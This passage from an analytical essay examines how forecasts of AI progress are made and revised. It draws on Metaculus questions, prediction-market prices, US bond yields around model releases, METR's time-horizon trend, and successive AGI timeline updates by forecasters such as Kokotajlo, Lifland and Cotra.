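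Metaculus forecasts scored 0.70 on average in the tournament that Prieto analysed. A forecast that treats every outcome in the range as equally likely scores zero. About 70% of the forecasts scored above zero, but the average for all such questions on the site was 2.17. Apparently, either the cash prizes did not help much or the questions were unusually hard.

### Two dates that don't add up

On a third Metaculus question, forecasters predict how many months will pass between weakly general AI and the first superintelligent AI. The question appears to define the later system as the general AI question does, so the forecast should be close to the gap between the median dates on the other two questions. It has been consistently shorter. When *Are Metaculus AI Timelines Inconsistent?* compared them, the gap was 57 months and the direct forecast was about 26. At the end of October 2025 the figures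 were 68 and 33 months, and in the second half of 2026 they were 38 and 28.

Some of this is arithmetic, because medians don't subtract. Suppose a forecaster considers three cases equally likely:

| Case | Weakly general AI | General AI | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2026 | 2027 | 1 year |
| B | 2027 | 2036 | 9 years |
| C | 2034 | 2035 | 1 year |
| Median | 2027 | 2035 | 1 year |

Her medians are eight years apart and her median gap is one year, without any contradiction in her beliefs.

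Each of the three questions also has a different group of forecasters. In October 2025, about 1,800 people had forecast the date of general AI, but only 332 had forecast the gap. Some forecasters forget to update one answer when they change another. The discrepancy shrank in 2026 because the forecast date for general AI moved closer much faster than the date for weak AI. A reader who treats the medians as one person's views will see changes of opinion that no individual forecaster had.

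### Betting on AGI

Prediction markets are supposed to improve on this because traders lose money when they are wrong. A contract pays a fixed amount if an event happens, so its price can serve as a rough probability.

On Manifold, people bet play money on the question *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* When the market opened, the Metaculus median was 18 October 2025, which implied better than even odds. By March 2025 the market price had fallen to 29%. Metaculus's quartiles implied about 31% in December 2024 and 25% in July 2025, so the bettors and the unpaid forecasters agreed closely. One trader cited *Montezuma's Revenge* and the requirement for a single system as reasons for betting "no".

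Traders bet real money on Kalshi, a regulated American exchange. Mammoth Times' *The Race to Singularity* (2026) reported in early February that they gave OpenAI a 42% chance of achieving AGI before 2030. On 3 April, Solflare's *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?* showed 44% for the same deadline, 26% for before 2028 and 15% for before 2027. The 2030 price had risen two points during two months of acclaimed coding model releases. Over roughly the same period, the Metaculus forecast for the arrival of general AI moved 14 months earlier.

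The real-money price therefore looks steadier, but it is for a different event, since Kalshi's contract pays out if OpenAI announces that it has attained AGI. A breakthrough at Anthropic or Google would not count, and OpenAI could make the announcement early for publicity or avoid the term AGI. Metaculus's quartiles in June 2026 implied about a 30% chance of general AI from any company before 2030, well below Kalshi's 44% for an OpenAI announcement. Traders who expected OpenAI to declare success by a loose standard could reasonably accept both estimates.

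The Kalshi prices are also odd if taken literally. They imply about a 15% chance of an announcement in the last nine months of 2026, equivalent to 20% a year, but only 13% a year from then until 2030. It is hard to see why an announcement should be more likely in 2026 than in 2028. In late October 2025, Metaculus users gave only a 1% chance that any major laboratory would claim AGI in the remaining two months of that year. Prices for unlikely events are often too high, because few people want to tie up 85 cents to earn 15 by betting against them.

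#### Locked-up money and thin trading

Distant deadlines make that problem worse. In April 2026, the 44% contract had three years and nine months to run. If a trader could earn 4% a year elsewhere and gets no interest on the money in the bet, each dollar she bets could instead have grown to about $1.16 by the end of 2029. Betting on "no" costs 56 cents, so she needs an expected payout of at least 65 cents and will bet only if she puts the chance of an announcement below 35%. Betting on "yes" costs 44 cents, so she will bet only if she puts the chance above 51%.

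People whose estimates lie between 35% and 51% have no reason to trade, so news that moved their estimates from 38% to 48% would not change the price. A stable price after a major release is therefore weak evidence that informed people considered the release unimportant. The range widens with the forecast horizon, and for a contract that expires in a month it is less than a percentage point wide. An exchange can narrow it by paying interest on open bets.

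Bettors using play money don't forgo interest payments, but they still can't use the same money for quicker wins. Thin trading is often a larger problem in play-money markets. Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, which resolves according to whether its creator feels comfortable calling the winning system AGI, had a price of 76% with only seven traders. With so few participants, a single bet can move the price sharply, adding noise that looks like over-revision in an error-on-revision test.

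Wording affects all of these forecasts. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, the blogger Alexander (2026) complains that markets and Metaculus cover few questions and that their resolution criteria keep misleading readers. He sees a solution in AI forecasters, which now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary forecasting questions. An AI could answer one carefully worded question about AGI every day, with no money tied up and no outdated forecasts from users who have stopped visiting the site. Alexander adds that researchers still have to find out how well this skill carries over to less ordinary questions, and the date of AGI is a very unusual one.

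## Bond yields around thirty AI model releases

Investors in thirty-year government bonds earn interest while they wait, so they avoid the problem that distorts distant bets on AGI. They aren't betting on AGI directly, but the return they demand depends on how they expect the economy to do over those decades. In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) argue that long-term interest rates would be much higher if investors expected AI to transform the world within that time.

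### Why expectations about AI should move interest rates

The argument is about the real interest rate, which is the interest left after inflation. Someone who expects to be ten times richer in twenty years would rather spend $100 now than save it, because the extra money will hardly matter to her by then. When most people think this way, fewer want to lend and more want to borrow, so borrowers have to offer higher rates. Fear of extinction also raises rates, because people have less reason to save money they may not live to spend.

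The simplest version is a formula that economists call the Ramsey rule:

real interest rate = impatience + growth ÷ σ

Here σ measures how readily people shift their spending from one year to another. If σ is 1 and impatience is 1% a year, per-person growth of 1% a year gives a real interest rate of 2%, and growth of 30% gives 31%. The yearly risk of extinction counts as part of impatience, so a 1% risk adds about one percentage point to the rate.

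Greater uncertainty about future income lowers the interest rate. Suppose someone who was sure of earning $100,000 learns that she will earn either $50,000 or $150,000, with equal odds. Her average income is the same, but with σ at 1, an extra dollar is worth twice as much to her in the bad case and two-thirds as much in the good case, or a third more on average. She therefore saves more. A new AI model that makes people expect faster growth but also fear for their jobs could raise or lower interest rates.

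In March 2026 Halperin put the thirty-year real rate at 2.75%, the highest in 20 to 25 years but within the historical range. He concluded in Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026) that markets were not predicting 30% growth with strong confidence. He added that it would be hard to tell from interest rates whether investors expected 5% growth.

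Even a substantial chance of explosive growth might not be obvious from bond yields. Suppose the real rate is normally 2% but would jump to 31% if explosive growth began in twenty years. If investors were certain this would happen, a thirty-year bond would yield about 11% a year. If they thought the odds were even, it would yield about 4%, and if they thought the chance was one in five, only 2.7%. The effect is small because most of the bond's value comes from the case in which growth stays normal. Halperin's figure is therefore compatible with a fair number of investors taking explosive growth seriously.

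The level of interest rates also depends on more than AI. *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets* (Robertson, 2026) linked high real rates to heavy borrowing by governments as well as AI companies. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) found that news about AI does not explain why the normal real rate in America has risen by about a percentage point since 2020.

### What happened around the releases

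Changes in interest rates over a few weeks are easier to connect with AI than the level of rates. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2025) studied US government bonds around major releases from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Their July 2026 version covers 30 release dates, from ChatGPT in November 2022 to GPT-5.2 in December 2025. They measured yields, the annual returns from holding a bond until it matures, over windows of 15 and 30 trading days on either side of each release.

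Bond yields fell around the releases. The average fall was more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities and lasted about six weeks after the release. Yields on inflation-protected bonds, which measure real rates directly, also fell.

Many other events moved bond yields in those three years, so the two economists checked how easily chance could produce such falls. In a permutation test, they drew 5,000 sets of random dates, with the same number in each year as the real releases, and repeated the calculation for each set. In the shorter window, fewer than 1% of the random sets gave a result for ten-year bonds as extreme as the real one. The test assumes that the timing of releases within a year is effectively random, which may be wrong if one company rushes out a model because a rival has just released one.

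Their time-shift test allows for such races by keeping the real, bunched release dates and sliding the record of yields up to 199 trading days earlier or later. It assumes instead that daily changes in yields behaved similarly throughout. Because it needs a long stretch of data after the last release, it leaves out every model released after 7 July 2025, which makes a real effect harder to detect.

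Andrews and Farboodi tested twelve combinations of bond type and maturity, so one result may look strong by chance. They corrected for this by comparing the most extreme of the twelve real results with the most extreme of the twelve in each random or shifted set. The table gives the corrected p-values, the probability of a result at least as extreme if releases had no effect. Researchers usually call a result significant when its p-value is below 0.05.

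| Releases | Permutation, 15 days | Permutation, 30 days | Time-shift, 15 days | Time-shift, 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 | 0.039 | 0.132 | 0.080 | 0.150 |
| Metaculus date moved earlier (17) | 0.007 | 0.040 | 0.030 | 0.120 |
| Metaculus date moved later (13) | 0.976 | 0.744 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

For all releases together, only one of the four results is statistically significant. That result is borderline, because its p-value doubles to 0.078 if the two windows count as two attempts.

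### Sorting the releases by Metaculus's AGI date

The evidence is stronger for releases that forecasters took as good news about AI progress. Andrews and Farboodi measured how Metaculus's median date for general AI changed between 15 trading days before each release and 15 trading days after it. The median moved earlier around 17 releases and later around 13. Yields fell mainly around the first group, where three of the four corrected results are statistically significant. Changes in yields around the second group were not statistically significant.

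A significant result in one group and not in the other doesn't prove that the groups differ. A more direct test is to rank all 30 releases by the change in the Metaculus date and by the change in yields, then check whether the rankings agree. They did in the shorter window, with a correlation of 0.50 for ordinary ten-year bonds and 0.61 for inflation-protected ones. Yields tended to fall more when the Metaculus date moved earlier by a larger amount. In the longer window, the correlations dropped to 0.15 and 0.22, too low to distinguish from zero with 30 cases.

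Some releases may also be in the wrong group, because any move in the median counts, however small, and Metaculus forecasters sometimes take months to respond to a release. The 30 dates also provide fewer than 30 independent observations, because five of them fall between 30 January and 27 February 2025 and their windows cover mostly the same days.

GPT-4 and the first Claude model appeared on the same day in March 2023, four days after the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank, when investors were buying government bonds for safety, which lowers yields. Leaving out that date, or any other single date, changes the results little. Leaving out some combinations of two or three dates makes the falls in the first group statistically insignificant, though yields still fall. The falls also remain when Andrews and Farboodi control for economic surprises, stock market volatility and the tone of the news.

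### Is there any sign of overreaction?

If investors had overreacted to the releases, yields should have moved back afterwards. They did not within six weeks, which is evidence against brief excitement that fades once people have tried the new model. Yields started to fall 10 to 15 trading days before the release, so by the end of those six weeks the decline had lasted eight or nine weeks.

Yields start to fall two or three weeks before a release, which early access for a few outside testers can hardly explain. METR, for example, had a version of GPT-4.5 only seven days before its release. Either rumours spread widely, or something unrelated to AI caused part of the fall.

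This study could not detect a slow reversal. Suppose yields fall by 0.1 points, half of that is an overreaction, and investors correct it evenly over the following year. Yields would rise by only about 0.006 points in the first six weeks, far too little to detect. Longer windows wouldn't help much, because 2025 had 16 release dates and the windows would overlap. The overreaction that Halperin and Mazlish found in economic forecasts took years to show up as errors.

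Thirty permanent falls of 0.1 percentage points would add up to three points, yet Halperin found real rates unusually high in early 2026. Yields must therefore have risen at other times. Gradual reversals of the falls could account for some of that rise, as could government deficits, the fight against inflation, or AI news on other days.

If investors use information well, it is also a little odd that yields fell on average across all 30 releases, because someone who noticed the pattern could have bought bonds before each one. Falls after the releases that impressed forecasters would not be odd on their own, since investors can't know in advance which those will be. Perhaps releases kept surprising investors in the same direction, which would suggest that investors revised too little each time. Or yields may have drifted up slightly on ordinary days as investors waited for news, like the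 forecaster whose probability usually falls a little and occasionally jumps. A drift of 0.004 points a day would offset all 30 falls.

### Why would good news about AI lower yields?

Under the Ramsey rule, faster progress toward an AI boom or catastrophe should have raised yields. Andrews and Farboodi first interpret the fall in yields using a simple model in which everyone shares the same prospects. In this model, the fall would mean that the average release lowered either expected consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome (extinction or limitless abundance) by about 0.1 points. Over 30 releases, these add up to roughly 1.5 and 3 points.

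Both totals are hard to believe. Long-run growth in rich countries is only about 2% a year, so a loss of 1.5 points would mean investors now expect near-stagnation. Investors' estimate of the yearly chance of catastrophe could fall by three points only if it started at 3% or more, and at that rate the world would have less than even odds of lasting 25 years. Less fear of catastrophe also can't be the whole explanation, because extinction would make ordinary and inflation-protected bonds both worthless. A change in its probability should therefore move both prices by the same proportion, but at long maturities ordinary bonds gained more.

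Interest rates for more than ten years ahead fell by about the same amount at every horizon. This does not fit the alternative explanation that uncertainty about the growth rate increased. Such uncertainty compounds over time, so it should lower the most distant rates most.

Unequal gains are a more plausible explanation. If AI enriches people who own shares while threatening other people's wages, those who hold safe bonds may expect to be poorer even as the economy booms. Blockworks reported that in Caleb Maresca's model of this, growth rises from 2% to 11% and the safe interest rate falls to near zero. A year earlier, Maresca had found in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025) that expecting transformative AI would raise rates, because people would race to build up wealth before it arrived. Maresca derived both results from reasonable assumptions, so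 theory alone does little to settle whether rates should rise or fall. Ricardo Caballero suggests a related mechanism, in which the gains go to wealthy households that save much of them, pushing rates down.

AI could also make government debt safer. *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, by Hanno Lustig, Kung and Paron, points out that faster growth raises tax revenue much more than government spending. It estimates that an extra 0.1 points of productivity growth a year would lower yields by about 0.7 points if markets fully priced it in. A 0.1-point fall in yields would thus require only a tiny improvement in the outlook for productivity growth. However, the price of insurance against an American default hardly moved around the releases. It should have fallen if investors had come to see the debt as safer.

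Other AI news has pushed yields up. Newsroom America's *AI Bond Boom Lifts US Treasury Yields, AMRO Analysis Finds* (2026) reports on a study of 14 bond sales by large technology companies. Ten-year government yields rose about 0.04 points more on days when these sales were announced than on other days, probably because investors had more long-term debt to absorb. Bad news for AI companies can also lower yields. In October 2026, yields fell sharply when AI shares dropped and investors rushed to buy safe bonds, according to MarketWatch's *The bond market now has an even bigger fear* (2026).

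### Open models and the opposite result

Björkegren (2026), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, added releases of open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, from companies such as Meta, Mistral and Alibaba. His sample has 24 closed releases and 23 open ones. Thirty-year yields fell by 0.13 to 0.18 percentage points around the closed releases and rose by 0.11 to 0.15 percentage points around the open ones. The average change across all 47 was close to zero.

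The rise around open releases is the less certain half of this result, since it weakens in some of Björkegren's checks. The gap between the two kinds of release is more robust. Beliefs about the pace of AI progress have difficulty explaining this gap, because Metaculus's AGI date moved similarly around both kinds. Investors may think that open models spread the gains more widely, or that more companies will borrow to build on them. Björkegren also divided the releases by quality, distance from the best existing model and country of origin, but none of these made a consistent difference.

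The direction in which the Metaculus AGI date moved also did not predict how yields moved. This contradicts Andrews and Farboodi's main finding, that yields fell around releases that brought the date forward. The sample behind this result has many more open models than theirs and ends in August 2025. When Andrews and Farboodi added 14 open releases from Meta and DeepSeek to their own sample, they still found the fall in yields, but the evidence for it was weaker.

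They also had to explain why yields did not rise around the 13 releases after which the date moved later. They suggest that even these releases were mildly good news. On another Metaculus question, the probability of human-level AI before 2040 rose by an average of 0.5 percentage points around these releases, compared with 1.3 around the other 17. But nearly all of that movement came in 2022 and 2023, because the probability has since stayed above 95%.

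### From bond yields to forecasts of AI progress

An investor who starts to expect AGI five years sooner might buy bonds because she fears for her wages, or sell them because she expects to be rich. Another might keep her expected date but buy bonds because she concludes from a new model that the profits will go to a few companies. Bond yields reflect all these views, so a researcher can't infer a change in the expected date from a fall in yields. Even if yields returned to their old level a year after each release, investors might have been right about the speed of AI progress and wrong only about who would benefit.

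## Forecasts built on METR's time-horizon trend

Some forecasters work from measurements of AI progress instead of market prices. Since 2025 they have extended the trend in METR's time horizon to predict when AI will take over software engineering and then AI research.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR pays skilled programmers, machine-learning engineers and security specialists to do self-contained computer tasks as fast as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person succeeds in one hour and another in four, the length is two hours. AI agents then attempt each task six times, and METR scores the attempts automatically as successes or failures. For each AI system, it fits a curve to the results:

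log-odds of success = *α* − *β* × log₂(task length)

The time horizon is the task length at which this curve crosses 50%, or 80% for the stricter version. METR tested GPT-5 in August 2025 and measured a time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%, according to tdo (2025) in *tdko's Shortform*, a series of LessWrong posts.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* corrects some common misreadings. A two-hour time horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the AI works. AI agents usually finish several times faster. The AI also doesn't have a 50% chance of success on every two-hour task. Of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always solved about a third, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The people METR timed knew little about the projects beforehand, so a two-hour task is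 one that would take a new employee two hours. Someone who already knew the project might need much less time.

### Why the estimated doubling time fell

METR's first results, from March 2025, showed the time horizon doubling about every seven months since 2019. Growth seemed faster from 2024 onward, but that estimate came from only six models. Version 1.1, which METR (2026) released in January 2026, had 228 tasks, up from 170, and 31 tasks of eight hours or more, up from 14. The table shows the doubling time for three trend windows under each version.

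| Start of trend window | Doubling time, first version | Doubling time, version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days (with old estimates for the earliest models) |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The drop in doubling time from 165 to 131 days came mostly from a change in measurement. On the new set of tasks, the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. Lowering the early estimates and raising the later ones made the trend steeper, even though the models had not changed. METR considers the new tasks an improvement, but thinks they probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty.

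The latest estimates are the least certain. Using version 1.1, METR estimated a 50% time horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, from late 2025. Its estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, was about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 longest tasks and used estimates for the rest, and AI could already do most of these long tasks at least some of the time. In May, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

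In November, METR published a new assessment with much longer and more open-ended tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the time horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months.

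### How the trend window drives long forecasts

In the spring of 2026 the longest 80% time horizon was about three hours. A working year is about 2,000 hours, and the number of doublings from one to the other is

log₂(2,000 ÷ 3) = 9.4

Reaching eight hours, one working day, takes only 1.4 doublings. The table shows how long each step takes if the doubling time stays constant.

| Doubling time | From 3 to 8 hours | From 3 to 2,000 hours |
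|---|---|---|
| 7 months (METR's original estimate) | 10 months | 5.5 years |
| 4.3 months (since 2023, version 1.1) | 6 months | 3.4 years |
| 4 months | 6 months | 3.1 years |
| 2.9 months (since 2024, version 1.1) | 4 months | 2.3 years |

If the time horizon doubles every seven months rather than every four, it reaches a working day about four months later and a working year more than two years later. As with Farmer and Lafond's cost data, it would therefore be hard to tell from next year's results that a forecaster had fitted the trend to a badly chosen period.

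The new tasks in version 1.1 alone bring the forecast date forward by more than ten months. A time horizon of one working year is 4.2 years away at the earlier doubling time of 165 days, but 3.4 years away at version 1.1's doubling time of 131 days.

Very short windows can make progress look too slow or too fast. In the first version of METR's estimates, the time horizon rose from 94 minutes for o3 in April 2025 to 173 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November, slightly less than one doubling in seven months. A forecaster using only those seven months would have concluded that the old, slower pace had returned. But Claude Opus 4.5 came out days later with a time horizon of 289 minutes, and including it cuts the doubling time to about four and a half months.

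### Todd's choice of a rate between the two trends

When Todd published an article on AGI in March 2025, it was unclear whether progress would stay on the faster trend or return to the older one, so his forecasts often fell halfway between the two. This is equivalent to setting *w*, the weight on the recent rate in the formula for blending rates, to about a half.

Suppose a forecaster in March 2025 starts from a 50% time horizon of one hour, roughly that of the best model at the time, and compromises between a doubling every seven months and one every four. Averaging the two rates, in doublings per month, gives a doubling every 5.1 months.

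| Assumed trend | Doubling time | 50% time horizon at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Older | 7 months | 8 hours |
| Halfway | 5.1 months | 17 hours |
| Recent | 4 months | 38 hours |

GPT-6 Astra reached a time horizon of a working week by November 2026, which is close to the table's last row, although METR measured it with different tasks. Todd concludes that the faster trend continued and that he should also have given more weight to further acceleration. By the spring of 2026 he had changed his approach, and he forecast that the longest 80% time horizon would rise from 1.5 hours to six by the end of the year. That implies a doubling about every four months, while the median members of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel were assuming seven or eight months.

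He gave the recent trend too little weight, which is the opposite of extrapolation bias. A weight of one half may still have been reasonable in March 2025, when the faster trend rested on so few models. One speed-up that lasted is too little evidence to determine how much weight the next one deserves.

### The AI Futures Project's revisions

The AI Futures Project has published more forecast revisions based on this trend than almost anyone else. Lifland compiled his own and Kokotajlo's median dates for AGI, which they now define as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The April 2026 figures in the table are derived from their statement that both medians shifted earlier by about a year and a half.

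| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2070 | – |
| Early 2020 | 2050 | – |
| November 2020 | 2030 | – |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2027 (December) | 2050 (July) |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| Around New Year 2025 | 2027 | 2032 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | End of 2030 | Start of 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |
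| November 2026 | Around the end of 2027 | Around the end of 2027 |

The early entries are rough because Kokotajlo's 2018 date comes from a 30% chance he gave for 2040, and his November 2020 date was for a "point of no return", not for AGI as he now defines it. His largest revision, from 2070 to 2030, came years before METR's trend existed. In 2022, Lifland moved his date from 2060 to 2050 after he and other forecasters badly underestimated progress on MATH and MMLU.

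#### April 2025 to January 2026: later dates

The AI 2027 scenario was published in April 2025 with two models forecasting when a superhuman coder would arrive. One extended METR's trend until it reached the task length that such a coder would need. The other started from a benchmark of AI research tasks and added time for each gap between the benchmark and real work. Their medians were 2027 and 2028. Lifland's own median was 2030, because he allowed for errors in the models.

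Over the following months both forecasters moved their AGI dates later. In July Lifland cited corrections to the forecasting models and a METR trial in which AI tools had slowed programmers down. In November he moved his date later again because of early results from a new forecasting model, which the group published in December. Most of his revision therefore came from changes to the models, and the METR trial was the main new evidence.

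Kokotajlo moved his forecast to the end of 2029 in August 2025 after talking with Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) estimated that the time horizon was doubling every 135 days that year, compared with 185 days in 2024 and 210 historically. Progress was about 50% faster than its historical rate, but Greenblatt had thought it might be even faster, perhaps reaching an eight-hour time horizon by August. Good progress can thus justify a later date if the forecaster expected even better, although the trend alone would suggest an earlier one.

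Some newspapers made the shift in Kokotajlo's forecast look larger than it was by comparing his later median with the scenario's 2027, which was the most likely single year. His median in April 2025 was already 2028.

#### April 2026: earlier dates

In April 2026, the AI Futures Project gave four reasons for moving its forecast dates earlier. It cited the newly tested models, a shorter doubling time (4 months for Kokotajlo and 4.5 for Lifland, down from 5.5), and its switch to METR's version 1.1. Kokotajlo had also lowered his estimate of the 80% time horizon an Automated Coder would need, from three years of work to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

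In a straight-line calculation with the old settings, growth from 1.5 hours to three working years (6,000 hours) takes 12 doublings, or 66 months. Kokotajlo's shorter doubling time cuts this to 48 months, and his lower requirement cuts it further, to 42. About three-quarters of the reduction comes from the doubling time and the rest from a changed assumption about what an Automated Coder needs. The group's actual model isn't a straight line, and it moved his date by only about 18 months.

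Much of the April revision to a shorter doubling time came from measuring past progress differently. Such a revision can be correct, but it isn't a reaction to a few exciting months. METR's switch to version 1.1 had by itself cut the doubling time since 2023 from 5.4 months to 4.3, a reduction almost as large as Kokotajlo's. The group also cited new models that had stayed on the fast trend and its own further analysis of old data.

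#### August 2026: other trends

In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote that using the time horizon had "huge weaknesses". Nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does. The group therefore added two other trends, AI company revenue and "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers.

The simple version of the uplift method assumes that the extra speed from AI, which is uplift minus one, grows exponentially. Kokotajlo put the current uplift at 2, the doubling time of the extra speed at 5 months, and the uplift of an Automated Coder at 20. The extra speed must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the Automated Coder would arrive in May 2028.

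Anthropic's staff surveys showed much faster growth. Reported uplift had risen from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so the uplift above 1 had doubled about every two months. At that rate, an Automated Coder would arrive in the spring of 2027. Kokotajlo lengthened the doubling time to about 3.5 months to allow for an unusually strong recent model, and then to five months, partly out of respect for colleagues who expected slower growth. He gave the newest data much less weight than a simple extrapolation would.

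Kokotajlo's median forecast for an Automated Coder moved from mid-2028 to November 2027, and Lifland's moved from mid-2030 to January 2030. Kokotajlo got similar dates from all three methods, which the group found somewhat encouraging. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because a temporary burst of progress in 2026 would have raised coding uplift, revenue and the time horizon together.

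#### November 2026: AI researchers in 2027

The November revision depended much more on new evidence, namely METR's estimate that Anthropic's pace had doubled. METR attributed perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI, and Lifland and colleagues converted this into a 1.7x speed-up from AI.

They then used several simple extrapolations to forecast when a superhuman AI researcher would arrive. Extending the recent rise in AI's research judgement gave July or September 2027. Extending the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI had taken over gave late 2027, and extending the speed-up its staff reported gave mid-2028. The group also ran its older model and kept only the runs that matched a 1.7-fold speed-up in November, which gave a median of February 2027. Also requiring a speed-up of only 1.2-fold in May made the date later.

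The similar results again come from closely related evidence, mostly about one company over one year. Selecting runs that match an estimate also makes the forecast depend on that estimate. METR would not have been surprised by an overall speed-up anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. The authors considered several explanations for why what they observed was so unlikely under their model, but reached no firm conclusion.

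#### Drift and reversal

Both forecasters moved their forecasts earlier until early 2025, later during 2025 and earlier again in 2026. Excluding each man's first revision, nearly four in five revisions went in the same direction as the one before. This suggests that they often revised by too little at a time, although medians can drift for good reasons. The two also work together and influence each other, so their two records provide little more evidence than one.

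The reversals suggest that Kokotajlo revised his forecast too much. Early in 2026, his distribution gave a 28% chance of transformative AI by January 2029. Suppose he would have said about 60% a year earlier, when his median was 2027, and at least 60% again in November 2026. The squares of the two 32-point changes add up to about 0.20. By Foster and Stine's rule, the squared changes in a forecast that starts at 60% should total 0.24 on average over its lifetime, so these two changes would account for most of that with more than two years left. The 60% figures are guesses, and one forecaster's record can exceed the average by chance. But if the November view is right, he erred in 2025 by moving his forecast to a later date, mainly because of revised models and disappointed hopes. Overreacting to fast progress would have made his forecast too early instead.

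### Cotra's revisions

A second series of forecasts comes from Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who now works at METR. In 2020 her median estimate for the arrival of transformative AI was about 2050, based largely on how much computing power training such a system might take. In 2022 it was about 2040. Her recent time-horizon forecasts are easier to check.

In January 2026, Cotra forecast that the 50% time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. The best model's horizon was then about five hours, and the trend since 2019 implied somewhat less than 20 hours by December. She went higher because the recent trend might be faster (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). Her forecast implies a doubling about every five months, which is nearly the same compromise between the long-run and recent trends as Todd's. In February, Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours, and by March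 she thought her forecast was much too low.

She then expected a time horizon of more than 100 hours by the end of 2026, though she thought the measure starts to break down at that length. The time horizon reported in November was "about a working week", or about 40 hours, which would grow to about 50 by the end of December if it doubled every 3.6 months. If so, she was right to raise her forecast, but only about half of the increase was justified on a log scale. This is one of the few signs in the recent record of a forecaster revising too far in response to fast progress. The evidence is weak because METR changed its tasks in between, "about a working week" is a round figure, and another company's model may have scored higher.

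Both long series of forecasts moved to earlier dates over the years, but Cotra's main error was repeatedly underestimating progress. Her January forecast was a cautious compromise, and the faster trend exceeded it.

### Curves that rise faster than exponentially

The pseudonymous blogger titotal criticised AI 2027's forecasting models in 2025 because they relied on faster-than-exponential curves with little data behind them. Some arithmetic shows why this matters so much. Suppose the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. The total time for *n* doublings is then

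4 × (1 − 0.9^*n*) ÷ 0.1 months

On this curve, the time horizon grows from 3 to 2,000 hours in 25 months and becomes infinite after 40 months. If the doubling time stays at four months, the same growth takes 37.5 months. But the two curves reach eight hours within a few days of each other, so they would be hard to tell apart with a year of data. Much of the long-range forecast therefore depends on the forecaster's choice of curve rather than on the data.

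AI 2027's curve showed an 80% time horizon of four hours at the end of 2025. In August of that year, β-redex pointed out that GPT-5 had reached only 25 minutes, and in May 2026 the best result was still just over three hours. The scenario's curve rose too early, but a gentler faster-than-exponential curve could still be right.

There is also a reason to expect the curve to bend upward eventually. A capable person can keep working on a project for years, correcting mistakes along the way. An AI that could do the same would succeed at tasks of any length a person can manage. Its time horizon would then be infinite, which a straight line on a log scale never reaches. The group's August update accepts that people strongly disagree about how sharply the curve should bend, which is partly why it turned to coding uplift, where the bend matters less.

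### Curves that flatten

Growth that looks exponential can be the first part of an S-curve. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fitted an S-curve to METR's first data and found that its turning point, after which growth slows, fell on 6 June 2025. The S-curve fitted the 15 leading models more closely than METR's exponential did.

However, the comparison is biased towards the S-curve because Ge and colleagues measured errors in units of time, so a 10% miss on a three-hour time horizon counts for far more than a twofold miss on a five-minute one. METR fits the logarithm of the time horizon, which gives equal proportional errors equal weight. An S-curve of this kind also reaches half its ceiling at the turning point. The best models of that summer had time horizons of about two hours, so the ceiling would be around three or four hours. METR measured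 a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 within two weeks of the paper's date.

Ge and colleagues wanted to show that exponential forecasts were fragile, not to make their own, and part of their argument still holds. They also built a model in which total capability is the product of two technologies, basic language models and reasoning. Each follows its own S-curve, and reasoning improves rapidly as the basic models level off. Growth in total capability can look exponential for a long time, but only while new breakthroughs keep coming. In their estimates, progress in reasoning would start to slow around June 2026. The 3.6-month doubling time in November shows no sign of that slowdown so far.

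METR argues that, in general, the early part of an S-curve looks just like an exponential, so small changes in the data produce very different estimated ceilings. This is a good reason to distrust any particular estimate, but it doesn't rule out a ceiling.

### Does task length measure difficulty?

Extending the trend to a working year assumes that each doubling represents roughly the same amount of progress. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this assumption on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They replaced METR's straight-line relationship between how long a task takes humans and how difficult it is for AI with a flexible curve. The curve was almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere. A rise from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

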